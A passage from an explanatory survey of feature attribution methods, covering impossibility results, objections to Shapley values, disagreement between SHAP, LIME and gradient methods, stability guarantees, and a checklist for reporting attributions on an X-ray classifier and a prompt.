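| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No change |
| D | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | Output falls |

Models A, B and C have the same score but respond differently to an increase. B and D respond identically near 1 but have different scores. The proof constructs models like these for any two descriptions by changing the function outside the range until the scores match.

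Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no method can have a few desirable properties at once, and that methods must therefore disagree. The original result, however, is about what people can infer from scores. Its proof uses models that are sums of single-feature functions, and all complete and linear methods with the same reference give the same scores for such models.

The theorem doesn't cover leave-one-out, RISE or LIME, because they are not complete. It also doesn't directly apply to a word that is either present or absent, because such a word can't change by a small amount. Leave-one-out gives the exact effect of removing one word.

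### Testing the model directly

The theorem requires a rule that works for every possible model, so scores might still be useful for the models that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on neural networks trained on five tables and three image collections. They used the scores to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on images.

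However, the image results provide little evidence about patches or objects, because the test changed one pixel's brightness by up to 10% of its range, while the SHAP scores came from blocking out groups of pixels.

Bilodeau and colleagues' solution is to skip the scores and query the model. To find out whether a feature matters, the analyst tries n random values within a distance δ and checks whether the output ever changes by at least ε. If L is the fastest rate at which the output can change, this kind of test never flags an insensitive model, and it detects a sensitive one with a probability of at least

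1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give 1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92. With ten pixels that vary together, it takes about 20,000 runs to exceed 90%, because the number of runs required grows exponentially with the number of features. L is also hard to determine for a real network. But an analyst who wants to test a specific edit, such as removing the hospital label, needs only a few runs and no value for L.

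### Objections to Shapley values as importance

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) had already given a simple example of a misleading positive score. The model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. At x = 1, the output and the Shapley value are both 2. The positive score may suggest that increasing x would raise the output further, but 2 is the highest possible output.

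They also object that the scores depend on which columns the analyst includes. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 once columns A and B are both known, so each gets a score of 1/2. If the analyst adds column C, an exact copy of B, and uses the conditional average, A gets 2/3 and B and C get 1/6 each, although the predictions haven't changed. B's and C's scores add up to only 1/3, less than B's original 1/2. If B is a sensitive attribute, two auditors of effectively the same model could reach different conclusions about how important B is.

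The independent average relies on impossible combinations of features, which people can exploit. Kumar and colleagues cite work in which researchers built models that discriminated on real data but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP uses, so the explanations made the models look fair.

Another of their examples works even when the features are independent. Let f = x₁x₂, where both inputs average 0. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10, each input gets a Shapley value of 5, but raising x₁ by one unit adds 10 to the output, while raising x₂ by one unit adds 1.

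To deal with copied columns, Christopher Frye and co-workers proposed using causal knowledge and averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If C is known to result from B, C gets a score of zero, and A and B keep their original scores. Kumar and colleagues object that the scores then depend heavily on how much the analyst knows about the causes.

Sarpong and Commey reply more generally that such failures come from unstated choices, or from using a method to answer a question it was not designed for. Stating the columns and the value function would explain why the two audits differ. But it wouldn't help someone decide whether to raise x, because the Shapley value doesn't measure the effect of raising x.

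Another criticism uses a logical definition of relevance. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) counts a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one set of features that guarantees the prediction but would no longer do so if any feature were removed. It shows that irrelevant features can have nonzero Shapley values and relevant ones can have values of zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables.

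An irrelevant feature can get a nonzero score. This happens, for example, with a model that outputs 1 if either of two inputs is 1. When the inputs are 1 and 0, the first alone guarantees the output, so the second is irrelevant. Yet if each input is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, the Shapley values are 3/8 and −1/8. The −1/8 is correct because learning that the second input is 0, before the first is known, lowers the expected output from 3/4 to 1/2. But it is misleading to read it as part of the reason this output had to be 1.

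### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods contradict each other. They then compared six methods on two tabular datasets, as well as a set of news texts and a set of photographs. For the news texts, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. When shown conflicting explanations, people relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or admitted not knowing what to do in 86% of their responses.

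These experiments used older models, such as a ResNet-18 for the photographs. Some of the methods also measure different things, such as rates of change and contributions. When LIME and KernelSHAP scored the same image segments, their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and another gradient method, which both scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) notes that the choice of reference can also cause methods to disagree. Methods can still disagree when they use the same units and hide them in the same way. For example, KernelSHAP found Delaunay's redundant code words much more reliably than LIME. Those tests had a known answer, so they could show which method was wrong.

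When two methods give different scores and the correct answer is unknown, Sarpong and Commey suggest checking for simpler causes first. The analyst confirms that both methods explain the same output and use the same units, compares their value functions and references, and then reruns each method with more masks or steps to measure its numerical error. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a real disagreement between the methods.

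Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that they are accurate. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods agree more closely. Two methods can also agree because they share a flaw, such as covering parts of the image with the same misleading grey patch.

Retraining a model can reverse the ranking of strongly correlated features, even when the new model is equally good. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that a single ranking for all such models must be wrong about some of them or leave the order undecided. A ranking can still be accurate for one fixed model, but this is another reason not to treat it as a fact about the world.

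### What stability guarantees cover

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, proved a limit on how much scores can change when the input changes slightly:

change in scores ≤ 2√d × L × change in input

Both changes are Euclidean distances, d is the number of units, and L is again the fastest rate at which the output can change. The formula holds for leave-one-out, Banzhaf and Shapley values with a fixed reference or the independent average. With 196 patches, 2√d is 28, so if L = 1 and the input changes by 0.01, the list of scores changes by at most 0.28. If L = 10, the limit is 2.8, which is too loose to be useful for most explanations of a probability.

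The conditional average has a looser limit on how far a small change in the input can move the scores, because changing the visible content can alter what the hidden content is likely to be. But if two models differ by at most 0.01 on realistic inputs, their scores with the conditional average differ by at most 0.01 × 2√d. With grey patches or the independent average, a similar limit requires the models to agree on unrealistic inputs too, so someone can change these methods' explanations of a model without visibly changing its predictions on real data.

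Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are often much too cautious. In experiments, Shapley values were more stable for networks trained with weight decay, which discourages large weights. But stable scores can still be wrong, since a method that always gave every unit zero would be perfectly stable.

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) test whether a prediction stays the same when more of the input is revealed. They start with an image that shows only the top-ranked patches. In one example, a vision transformer recognised a loggerhead sea turtle from only the patches that LIME chose, but revealing three more patches changed the prediction to "coral reef".

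An explanation is *hard stable* up to r units if revealing any r or fewer additional units leaves the prediction unchanged. The *soft stability* rate is the share of such additions that leave it unchanged. To estimate the rate, the analyst tries N random additions. The estimate is within ε of the true rate with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the accepted chance of error, if

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

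For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, this gives 185 runs, however many units the input has.

If none of 59 random additions changes the prediction, the analyst can be 95% confident that at most 5% of all additions would change it. Jin and colleagues describe this as certifying hard stability, but it allows many exceptions. When 49 of 196 patches are visible, there are about 530,000 ways to reveal up to three more, and 5% of those is more than 26,000.

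An earlier method, MuS (Xue et al., 2023), rules out all exceptions, but only for a modified model that averages its predictions over random masks. If each unit stays visible with probability 1/4, the guarantee covers at most two added units, and the averaging makes the model less accurate.

In Jin and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, LIME and SHAP explanations were more stable than gradient-based ones, and all of them were more stable than random selections. The methods were harder to tell apart on text. A high stability rate doesn't show that the scores are right, or even that the visible patches support the original prediction, because the test compares each result with the prediction for the masked image. If the model classifies the masked image as a crossword puzzle and gives the same label in every comparison, the rate is 100%.

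### What to report for an image and a prompt

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. The table applies it to the imaginary X-ray and to the earlier prompt "The meeting has moved to Friday. Answer briefly. When is the meeting?"

| Item | X-ray | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model and output | Classifier version; log-odds of pneumonia | Model version; log-probability of "Friday" after "On" |
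| Units and display | 196 square patches; signed scores, no smoothing | First two sentences; the question always stays |
| Reference | Average grey of the training scans | The question alone |
| Meaning of "hidden" | Patch turns grey | Sentence disappears; answer stays fixed |
| Choice of masks | KernelSHAP with paired random masks | All four masks |
| Mathematical properties | Scores add up to the difference from an all-grey image | Scores of 1.50 and 0 add up to the gain over the question alone |
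| Precision | Number of masks, random seeds, spread between runs | No sampling error; variation between identical runs |
| Sanity check | Scores from copies with random weights | The same, if the weights are available |
| Faithfulness and stability | Comparison with random rankings; scores after slight noise | All four outputs; scores after rewording |
| Known risks | Grey patches may distort predictions; neighbouring patches share evidence | Fixed answer doesn't show what the model would write instead |

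Changing one row can change which part of the prompt ranks first. "Answer briefly" ranked first when the output was the whole answer "On Friday", but not when it was only the token "Friday".

Sarpong and Commey use a credit model and an image classifier as examples, and they regard attribution for large language models as largely unsolved. When the input is a prompt, the report should also include any hidden instructions and, if the model writes new answers, the settings that control random sampling.

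It would be useful to add an item to the checklist for the conclusion the analyst wants to draw. For the prompt, the conclusion could be that removing the sentence about Friday lowers the probability of "Friday" after "On" from 0.90 to 0.20.
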